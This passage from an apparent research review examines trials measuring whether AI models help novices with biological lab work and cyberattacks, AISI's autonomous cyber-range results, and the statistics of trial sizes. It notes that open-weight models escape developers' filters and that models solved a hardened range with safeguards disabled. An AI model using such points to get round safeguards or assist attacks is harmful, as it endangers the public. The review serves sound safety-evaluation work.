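People in the AI group did use the models, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. But over the eight weeks they became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description.

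The chat logs show that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. The models were less helpful with cloning, which begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. They often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but was no quicker to request the right ones.

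*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND reanalysis published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, found that many people in the AI group used the wrong DNA for cloning. The original data had seemed to show that most people requested the right materials and then failed at the bench. Of the 60 people in the group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues counted 56 as having requested the right ones, and only 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method.

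So 31 people had a plan that could not have worked, however well they carried it out. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% based on the original count. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That would be almost a third of the AI group, compared with the 18% of the control group who completed the task. The projection is probably too high, because people who can find the right plan may also be better at lab work. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so hands-on work remained a serious obstacle.

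Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. But their evidence is about the models' advice, and only a new trial can show whether novices do better with it.

### Hands-on skill or skill with chatbots

On its face, the trial supports the view that physical skill is the bottleneck. Models that outscored experts on written virology tests made no clear difference when people had to do the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* interprets the result this way, attributing the small effect to the need for dexterity, familiarity with equipment and other skills that are hard to convey in text.

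The overall result is consistent with tacit skill being the main barrier, but the results for individual tasks fit that explanation less well. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the control group taught themselves to do it from the internet, and models appeared to help most there. Models gave no visible help with cloning, where much of the difficulty could have been solved on a computer. If tacit skill had been the main barrier, the pattern should have been closer to the reverse, with models helping more with cloning than with cell culture.

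*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that inexperience is a weak defence in general, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial's cell culture results support this argument, but the completion rate for the whole core sequence is harder to reconcile with it. That rate was about 6% after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

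Another objection to the bottleneck reading is that the novices had not learned to use the models well. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors notes that a trial measures the combined ability of a model and its users. People may be slow to learn what a model can do. The models could interpret photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one, even when a photograph of a struggling cell culture might have led to a diagnosis. All participants had four hours of training in using AI, but examples from the study were deliberately left out.

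If this explanation were right, we would expect people who used the models more, or had more experience with them, to do better. Hong and colleagues could check this only in cell culture, the one task with enough successes, and found that neither heavier use, nor more uploaded images, nor previous experience with chatbots predicted success. This is weak evidence against the explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide any benefit. The number of prompts also doesn't measure their quality. In the Scale AI trial, novices often scored below the models they were consulting, so poor use of a good model is a real possibility.

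The two explanations may imply the same trend. A model that gives the right answer to a poorly phrased question requires less skill from its user, so better models could reduce the problem even if users learned nothing. The bottleneck view, by contrast, predicts a small effect however good the models and their users become. A mid-2025 trial that gave participants four hours of training cannot test that prediction, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

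The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and it made some tasks, especially cloning, simpler than they are in practice. But participants could not ask anyone for advice, even on a public forum.

### Were novices the right people to test?

Critics of the trial argue that it measured the wrong group, because experts know what to ask a model and can tell when an answer is wrong, so they should benefit from a new model before beginners do. If they are right, a company that waits for novices to succeed before it strengthens its safeguards may by then have been helping more capable people for years.

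The argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them, perhaps more than a thousand for every person with a doctorate in biology. If the wish to kill on a large scale is equally rare in both groups, nearly everyone who has it is a novice. But the argument works only if novices have a realistic chance of success, and the completion rate of about 6% for a simplified task suggests that most have very little chance. It also leaves out people in between, such as graduates with a year or two of laboratory work, who are more numerous than experts and much more capable than beginners.

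The researchers largely accept the objection. Hong and colleagues suggest that expertise may explain why their result differs so much from recent demonstrations of AI speeding up trained scientists' work. Active Site suggests the method could be extended to PhD students. In the METR post, the co-author says the trial directly tests only one threat, novices using AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do, and calls for pilot studies with experts to begin now.

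Trials with experts will be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit and vary much more in skill than beginners do, so a small trial could easily put the best people in one group by chance. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with a model and one without, and compare the two results. Success is also harder to define, because the worry about experts is often that a model will help them do something new, and there is no established protocol for grading that. Such studies also need stricter oversight, since a success could itself be dangerous.

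### One generation of models

Active Site has committed to repeating the trial, but no one has published a repeat with 2026 models or a comparable laboratory trial with experienced participants. Hong and colleagues also cite hands-on work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which they class among the small or short studies. The pilots used older models, but their tasks were too different and their groups too small for them to serve as earlier points on a trend. The laboratory evidence therefore covers one generation of models, from mid-2025.

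Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. In the METR post, the co-author proposes running a trial about every six months, regardless of when particular models are released. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks cost, but it occupied four people for more than a year. According to METR, skilled staff are scarcer than money, and adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants.

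Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters what a repeat of the trial would find. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, the expected increase by 2026 would be only one or two more successes.

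## Cyber trials and the move to testing models alone

Hacking needs no laboratory or special materials, so a trial can cover a whole attack in a few hours. Yet few researchers have run controlled trials in which people attack computer systems with and without a model. AI developers and governments have mostly tested how well models hack on their own, which is quicker but doesn't measure how much a model helps a person.

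### Meta's trial of Llama 3

In 2024, Meta tested whether Llama 3 405B, its largest Llama 3 model, made people better at hacking (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Meta recruited 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security, with experience such as professional penetration testing, and the other 31 had technical backgrounds but no such expertise.

Each participant spent an hour attacking a practice computer with only a search engine, then an hour attacking a different one with the search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama 3. Both were among the easy computers on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. Meta divided each attack into four phases, from finding the target to taking full control of it. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer checked their claims against a record of what they had typed.

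The novices completed 39 of a possible 124 phases (31%) in the hour with the model and 32 of 124 (26%) in the hour without it, a gain of 22% (p = 0.34). If each phase is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter fewer phases with the model to nearly twice as many. With or without the model, the average novice got only slightly past the first phase, and none took full control of a computer. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model (p = 0.75).

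Novices also finished each phase an average of 9 minutes and 12 seconds faster with the model, and experts 1 minute and 44 seconds faster. But these averages cover only people who reached the same phase in both hours, and everyone used the model in the second hour, after an hour of practice. Meta randomised which computer each person attacked first, but not whether they started with the model. Letting half the participants start with it would have balanced the effect of practice.

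Practice would make the model look more helpful than it was, but other features of the trial could have made it look less helpful. Some sessions may have run late and left people hurrying through the second hour. One participant let the model finish its long answers because they thought the observers would want the full text. Wan and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the differences came from the model, chance or bias.

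Participants were again poor judges of how much the model helped them. Of the 31 experts, 17 thought they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, although as a group the experts completed slightly fewer phases with it. Across all participants, the amount of time people saved was almost uncorrelated with how helpful they found the model.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main technical report, summarises the cyber result as "insignificant uplift". It also describes a separate trial in which teams of two had six hours to plan a chemical or biological attack. Meta again found no significant uplift. It reports that a power analysis had shown the sample to be large enough, but does not give the number of teams or their scores.

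### A randomised trial with the models of 2025

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a larger trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants, some of them novices and others with more technical skill. Half had no access to AI, and the other half could use models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

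Participants attempted three complete attacks of increasing difficulty. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI, so those attacks provide little evidence about the models' effect. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. RAND says its estimated effects on attack completion were generally not statistically significant.

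RAND's summary gives no error margin for the 18-point increase, but it could be wide. For example, if there were 40 novices in each group and their completion rate rose from 20% to 38%, the 95% interval would run from about 1 point worse to 37 points better. The apparent difference between novices and technical participants would be even less certain.

Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were not significant either. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seemed to help more by giving people the basic skills or motivation to start than by improving their performance throughout. Active Site saw something similar in the laboratory, where people with models started sooner and got further but rarely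 finished.

Half of RAND's participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Meta used an unmoderated model. It also gave people one hour for each attack and counted the phases they completed, while RAND gave people up to eight hours and counted only finished attacks as successes. Because of these differences, comparing the two results cannot show whether uplift grew between 2024 and 2025.

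### Contests and studies of defence

A much larger dataset comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on Hack The Box with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 18 to 36 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

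However, the teams chose whether to enter with AI, and people who can set up a hacking agent may also be more skilled or more committed. The gap was widest among lower-ranked teams and narrowed towards the top, which fits RAND's larger estimate for novices. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Hack The Box benchmarks in which teams with AI were faster, but the top human team solved more challenges.

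Academic researchers have also studied people doing defensive work. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), participants improved significantly at detecting intrusions when they worked with a model. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had up to 30 minutes to repair each of four flawed programs, two with a model and two without, and could search the web throughout. Better defence might offset some of the help that models give attackers, but these studies don't measure that help.

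Of these studies, only Meta's and RAND's are controlled trials of attack, and only RAND randomly assigned people to have a model or not. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research indicating that AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks, but reports of real attacks can't replace controlled trials because nobody knows how the same attackers would have done without AI.

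### From a model's score to a novice's gain

RAND's trial was out of date by the time it appeared in May 2026. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reported results on the same challenges for Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real knowledge of hacking into their prompts and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

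A result like this is evidence about uplift even though no novice took part. If a model can finish a task unaided, a novice who can hand it over gets the model's success rate without needing any skill at the task. Let *m* be the model's success rate alone, *h* the chance that a novice hands the task over properly and leaves the model to do it, and *c* the success rate of people with only the internet. If a proper handover and the model's success are independent, novices with the model should succeed at least *h* × *m* of the time, so the absolute uplift is at least *h* × *m* − *c*.

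Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of attempts, half of novices can hand it the whole task, and 2% of the control group succeed. At least 45% of novices with the model should then succeed, an uplift of at least 43 points. The uplift may be larger, since some novices who can't hand over the whole task might succeed with partial help.

The minimum is informative only when the model does well alone and people without it do badly. If 60% of the control group succeeded in the same example, the minimum would be −15 points, which is too low to be useful. A model that always fails alone also gives no useful minimum, but it could still provide uplift, because a person and a model may manage together what neither can do alone. Low unaided scores therefore don't prove that a model is safe.

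Testing a model alone provides a value for *m* but not for *h*. The Scale AI trial showed that people don't reliably hand over even a written question. To hand over an attack, a person has to install an agent, describe the goal and notice when the agent gets stuck. RAND's researchers did this themselves, and their claim that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same is plausible but untested. Schachner and Wachter (2026) watched an undergraduate with no hacking experience use an AI agent framework on a national cybersecurity challenge, but a case study of one student cannot provide a value for *h*.

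In RAND's test, one model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. RAND treats this as a warning about attackers exploiting systems that someone else has already broken into. It also slightly complicates the results, because not every solution started from scratch.

Safeguards can greatly reduce *h*. If they stopped nine out of ten novices who could otherwise hand over the task, the success rate in the first example would fall from 45% to 4.5%, and the minimum uplift from 43 points to 2.5. Developers can also restrict who may use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But these protections may only delay the uplift, because people can run open-weight models, whose files are public, without the developer's filters. AISI found in 2025 that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cyber, and later measured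 a smaller gap. It cautioned that open-weight models might take longer to match the more recent jumps.

Even when *m* is high in a test, it may also be much lower against a real target. AISI's early *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a clumsy attack could score as well as a stealthy one. They also started with the attacker already inside the network. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need defenders who can detect an attack and respond. AISI also allowed models up to 100 million tokens (the units of text they process) on each range, and a novice might not pay for that many.

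*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a more formal way to estimate uplift from benchmark scores. The researchers first estimated the risk from an attack without AI. They then asked cybersecurity experts to estimate, with confidence intervals, how a model with a given benchmark score would change each factor in that risk, such as the attacker's chance of success. They also tried using language models in place of the experts. The method makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but converting a score into uplift still depends on judgement until someone tests the result in a trial.

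### Unaided results from 2023 to late 2026

AISI has the most useful public series of results because it has tested models from several companies over more than three years. The results measure what models can do alone, not uplift, so if a model's score doubles, people do not necessarily get twice as much help from it.

DIGIT reported that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. Models' results in other tests that year were still uneven. In April, Anthropic entered Claude in the qualifying round for the hacking contest at DEF CON, a security conference, and it solved no challenges. In June, at a contest run by Airbnb, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place among about 180 teams. It solved only two more over the next two days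 and finished 39th.

By spring 2026, the strongest models were completing most of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder reports that the difference between the top two is within the margin of error.

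Single tasks don't show whether a model can carry out a long attack, so AISI also uses cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI built the third, Zero Energy, after models began to finish the first.

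| Reported | Model | Range | Result without human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average, never finished |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 22 of 32 steps on average, finished 3 of 10 runs |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 2 of 10 runs |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 runs |
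| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished every completed run |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the GPT-5.5 figure at the time, and AISI later gave it as 3 of 10. Differences of this size mean little with only ten runs. Even the increase from three completions to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the versions were equally good. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, is better evidence of improvement.

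Scores also depend on how much computing a model may use, so comparisons between generations are fair only at equal computing budgets. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the first two ranges. Each time AISI multiplied the budget by the same factor, models completed roughly the same number of extra steps, and it saw no sign of levelling off.

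For that reason, AISI caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of how long time horizons take to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Time horizons would grow nearly threefold a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

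Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, but AISI could no longer measure by how much. Only six tasks in its suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite was too easy to measure its limit. Many of the human times are experts' estimates rather than measurements, though AISI found that leaving out any single model barely changed the earlier doubling time.

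Zero Energy was meant to be much harder than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. The two models found routes that AISI had left unintentionally. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could get them to do. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

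Some people doubt that results like these translate into danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the threat from Mythos Preview and pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. More benchmark scores can't settle that argument, because both sides can agree on what the models do in a test and still disagree about how much they would help an attacker against a defended network.

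### What growth in cyber would mean

Neither view is a reason to expect cyber uplift to stay flat as models improve, but the human trials don't yet show whether it has grown. Meta and RAND used different tasks, and the gains they each measured for novices could have been due to chance.

RAND's later test of Claude Code is the best available evidence, though indirect, that uplift is growing. Almost nobody with a 2025 chatbot succeeded at the harder attacks, so absolute uplift was close to zero. If half of novices could hand those attacks to a 2026 agent that solves them reliably, uplift would be close to 50 percentage points. The calculation for Anthropic's virology protocols suggested the same kind of sudden rise.

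Between RAND's tests, however, the models improved and also went from giving advice to doing the work. Meta's participants had to copy text between the chatbot and their computer, and a novice who misunderstood an instruction could easily get stuck. An agent types the commands and reads the results itself. To separate the effects of the two changes, RAND would need to run the 2025 models as agents, or give people the 2026 models only as chatbots.

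If a large trial gave novices 2026 agents without safeguards and still found no uplift, the result would seriously weaken the not-yet view. The most likely explanation would be that people are bad at delegating work to agents, a problem that better models might reduce only slowly. A null result with safeguards on would be much weaker evidence, since refusals alone could explain it.

A large gain would support the not-yet view in cyber, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could accept it without changing position on biology. In cyber, an agent makes up for a novice's lack of skill by doing the work itself instead of teaching the skill. It can't do laboratory work in the same way. The closest equivalent would be to hand the bench work to trained staff or an automated laboratory, which none of the laboratory trials allowed.

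## Whether the studies were large enough to detect an effect or a trend

Most uplift trials on misuse found no statistically significant effect, either because the models gave little help or because the trials were too small to detect it. Power calculations show how large an effect each trial could have detected. They also show that establishing whether a newer model helps more than an older one would take many more people than most teams have recruited.

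### The smallest effect a trial can detect

The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true effect that a trial would find with a chosen power, usually 80%. For a difference between two average scores, it is approximately:

*MDE* = *k* × √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people (or teams) in the AI group and the control group, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of their scores. The square root is the standard error, which is how far chance typically moves the measured difference from the true one. The multiplier *k* is 2.8 for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power) and about 2.5 for a one-sided test. Very small groups need a slightly larger multiplier. Because the group sizes are under a square root, halving the MDE requires four times as many people.

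Mouton and colleagues report a difference of −0.22 points and a t-value of −0.49 for RAND's trial of attack plans. The t-value is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error is about 0.45 points. Multiplying the standard error by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 1.3 points, or 1.4 after allowing for the small number of teams.

Mouton and colleagues put the detectable change at about one point, which is roughly the measured difference at which their result would have become significant. But if the true effect were exactly one point, the measured difference would fall below that threshold about half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For a true effect of half a point, the power would be about 17%. To detect a half-point effect with 80% power, the RAND study would have needed around 50 teams in each group, or 300 people in total.

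The table applies the same method to other trials. It assumes two-sided tests, except for OpenAI, which used one-sided tests.

| Trial and outcome | AI group | Control group | Smallest detectable effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: attack plans | 8 teams | 4 teams | 1.3 to 1.4 points out of 9 | −0.2 points |
| OpenAI: experts' accuracy, single test | 25 | 25 | 0.7 standard deviations | At least 0.47 |
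| OpenAI: the same, corrected for 50 tests | 25 | 25 | 1.1 standard deviations | At least 0.47 |
| Anthropic: planning with Claude Opus 4 | About 9 | About 9 | 18 to 55 percentage points | 38 points |
| Amazon: new biological plans, single test | 49 | 90 | 0.5 standard deviations | – |
| Active Site: all three core tasks | 77 | 76 | 15 percentage points | −1.4 points |
| Active Site: cell culture | 77 | 76 | 21 percentage points | 13.6 points |

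OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. The experts' gain of 0.88 points would have been significant without a correction for multiple comparisons, so it was probably at least 0.47 standard deviations. If the true effect was 0.47 standard deviations, a test corrected for 50 comparisons would have detected it about 7% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would have required about 140 people per group with the correction and about 55 without it.

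OpenAI kept the trial small partly to limit how many people learned about making biological threats. Trials that use harmless stand-in tasks, such as Active Site's, largely avoid this problem.

The range of minimum detectable effects (MDEs) for Anthropic's planning trial is wide because the company did not say what its margins of error represent. The MDE is 18 points if they are standard deviations, 26 if they are 95% confidence intervals and 55 if they are standard errors. On the first two readings, the trial was large enough to detect the 38-point gain with Opus 4. It was large enough to detect the 21-point gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 only if the margins are standard deviations.

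*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks evaluators to state what an uplift experiment has and lacks the statistical power to show. Evaluators would at least need to define the margins, since readers can't work out the power without them.

Amazon's trial was much larger, but its many measures reduced its power. If Gupta and colleagues corrected for about 30 measures, as their grading scheme for biology implies, the minimum detectable effect for new plans rises from 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. More participants would only partly solve this, because Amazon also required a measured gain of at least 10% of the scale on both new and revised plans. If the two results were independent, a model with a true effect of exactly 10% on each would pass only about one time in four, however large the trial.

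The Los Alamos laboratory pilot had five people in each group, so the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least four more people had succeeded in one group than in the other. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* plays down the importance of statistical power, but says a larger study is more likely to capture important ways people and models interact.

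### Why Active Site's trial had less power than planned

In the Active Site study, Hong and colleagues calculated the sample size in advance. They assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. They needed about 75 people in each group to detect that difference with 90% power in a one-sided test, and they recruited slightly more. But only 6.6% of the control group and 5.2% of the AI group completed all three tasks.

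Hong and colleagues based their planning figures on separate assumptions about each task. They assumed that the control group would succeed at rates of 53% in cell culture, 58.5% in molecular cloning and 42% in virus production. The actual rate was close to the assumption in cell culture (55%) but far lower in cloning (18%) and virus production (12%). They also expected models to help most with cloning, raising the success rate by 27 percentage points, but the trial found no gain on that task.

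After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%. They expressed effects as odds ratios, which compare the two groups' ratios of successes to failures. The trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, equivalent to a success rate of about 12% with a model, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, equivalent to about 17.5%. Even if models had multiplied the success rate by more than two and a half, the trial would have had more than a one-in-four chance of missing the effect.

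For success rates, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = *k*² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates without and with a model. Detecting a 15-point rise, from 6.6% to 21.6%, requires about 80 people in each group. Detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, requires about 320. Active Site's trial was nearly large enough to detect a 15-point rise in a two-sided test, but had only a quarter of the people needed to detect a doubling.

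When few people in the control group succeed, a given ratio between the two groups' success rates is harder to detect, but a given absolute difference is easier to detect. If 40% of the control group had succeeded, detecting a 15-point rise would have taken about 170 people in each group instead of 80. Whether the trial was large enough therefore depends on whether the concern is that a model doubles a small chance of success or that it adds many successes.

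RAND's cyber trial was also too small. With 40 novices in each group and a 20% success rate without AI, the minimum detectable effect would be about 28 points, well above the 18-point gain that Aguirre and colleagues measured on the easiest attack. Detecting a difference between the gains of novices and technical participants is even harder. Their gains differed by 13 points, but with groups of about 40, the trial could reliably have detected only a difference of around 40 points or more. Testing for a trend across models is difficult for the same reason, since it also compares one effect with another.

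### Detecting growth takes about four times as many people

Suppose a trial needs *N* people, split equally between two groups, to detect an effect of size *d*. A newer model doubles the effect to 2*d*, so the growth is also *d*. A second trial of *N* people would not be enough to detect that growth, because the measurements from both trials contain chance error.

In the first trial, each group has *N*/2 people. If scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the variance of the measured effect (the square of its standard error) is:

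*s*²/(*N*/2) + *s*²/(*N*/2) = 4*s*²/*N*

To detect *d* with the chosen power, *d* must equal *k* times the standard error, so *N* = 4*k*²*s*²/*d*².

Researchers measure growth by subtracting the first trial's effect from the second's. The errors in separate trials are independent, so their variances add. If each trial has *M* people, the variance of the measured growth is:

4*s*²/*M* + 4*s*²/*M* = 8*s*²/*M*

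Detecting growth of *d* therefore requires *M* = 8*k*²*s*²/*d*² people in each trial. This is 2*N*, twice the size of the original trial, so the two trials need 4*N* people in total.

Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes about 125 people. Showing that a newer model has doubled that effect would take about 500, and showing that it has increased the effect by only half would take about 2,000.

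The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size can detect an effect of at least about 0.53 standard deviations. Growth in the effect from one such study to another must be larger still, at least about 0.75 standard deviations, to be detected.

A larger second trial would make a trend easier to detect, but only up to a point, because the error in the first trial's estimate remains. Even a trial with unlimited participants and the same design as OpenAI's would have less than 80% power, in a two-sided test, to detect an increase in the effect of less than about 0.8 standard deviations over the 2024 result. For RAND's trial of attack plans, the limit is about 1.3 points. The uncertainty about how much the 2023 models helped will remain unless researchers still have access to those models and test them again.

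Studies need many more participants when success is rare. Suppose one model raises the completion rate in Active Site's trial from 6.6% to 13.2%, and a later one raises it from 6.6% to 19.8%. Showing that the later model's effect is larger would take about 2,900 people across two trials. Forecasters expected 5.2% of people with models to succeed in 2025 and 7% in 2026. Detecting that rise would take about 2,800 people with models in each year, plus any control groups.

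The calculations also apply to claims that uplift has stayed flat. Two small trials with similar results are weak evidence of that, because the interval for the difference between them may include a doubling of uplift. To support a claim of no growth, researchers need an interval narrow enough to rule out growth that would matter.

### Why small trials overstate the effects they find

A trial's measured effect is the true effect plus chance error. In a small trial, only a large measured effect is statistically significant, so if the true effect is modest, the result can be significant only when chance has inflated the measured effect.

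Suppose a model improves scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and many teams each run one trial with 25 people in each group and a one-sided test. A team needs a measured effect of about 0.47 standard deviations for a significant result. About 28% of the teams will get a significant result, and those teams' estimates will average 0.64 standard deviations, more than twice the true effect.

If every team published its result, the overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out. The bias appears when people publish, or pay attention to, mainly the significant results. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether their results were typical.

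Selecting results in this way can also create a false trend. If chance inflated the best-known result for an old model, an accurate trial of a new model might seem to show that uplift had shrunk. Uplift might also seem to grow, even when the models are equally helpful, if early null results are reported as reassurance but later trials get attention mainly when their results are alarming.

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, when researchers in the social and behavioural sciences repeat a study, they typically find an effect less than half the original size. The guidelines therefore recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. They also advise reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals and describing how strong the evidence is instead of simply labelling it significant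 or not significant.

The stricter significance threshold makes false positives rarer, but keeping the same power requires about 70% more participants. Without them, trials miss more real effects and overestimate the ones they detect by even more, because only the largest estimates pass the threshold.

Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science. A team that plans its trial around an overestimate will recruit too few people to detect the real effect. Even if the forecasters had been right about the effect in Active Site's trial, the trial would have had about 77% power, less than the 90% its researchers had planned for.

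### Getting more information from each participant

Recruiting thousands of people for laboratory work is unrealistic, so better study designs matter as much as larger samples. One improvement is to grade partial success, because under pass/fail grading someone who almost succeeded gets the same score as someone who never started. If people's performance follows a bell curve and only 6.6% reach the pass mark, a trial that counts passes needs nearly four times as many people as one that measures performance directly.

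Hong and colleagues recovered some of this lost information by analyzing 22 intermediate steps. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also recommended measuring parts of a task separately. Because some early steps take little skill, researchers should choose the steps, and say how much each matters, before they see the results.

Pooling evidence across tasks also makes the estimates more precise. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the pooled model's interval for Active Site's three core tasks is about half as wide as the raw one. Getting an interval that narrow without pooling would have taken nearly four times as many participants. The extra precision is only as reliable as the assumption that AI models affect the tasks in similar ways.

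A trial also needs fewer people if it tests each person both with and without a model and compares the two scores. When the scores have a correlation of 0.5, it needs a quarter as many people as a trial that compares separate groups, though each person does twice the work and the two tasks must be equally hard on average.

The most useful change for measuring a trend is to test old and new models in the same trial. Researchers can randomly assign people to the old model, the new model or the internet alone, then compare the two AI groups. If the new model doubles the old one's effect, the two AI groups differ by as much as the old model's group differs from the internet-only group, so three groups of the original size are enough. This takes 1.5*N* people instead of 4*N*, or about 190 instead of 500 in the earlier example.

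This design also keeps changes in the internet, the graders and people's familiarity with chatbots from affecting the comparison, because everyone takes part at the same time. Anthropic used it to compare Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but with very small groups. Active Site and RAND's cyber researchers offered several models, but participants could choose among them, so those trials can't isolate each model's effect.

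Developers would have to keep old versions available and unchanged. One cyber researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun refusing more requests while the team was designing its study. Interviewees proposed that developers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a trial, and that organisations build shared libraries of tasks. Aguirre and colleagues also want researchers to standardise uplift tests for cyberattacks. If two studies use different tasks, larger samples make each estimate more precise, but the studies still measure different things.

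### Trials twice a year

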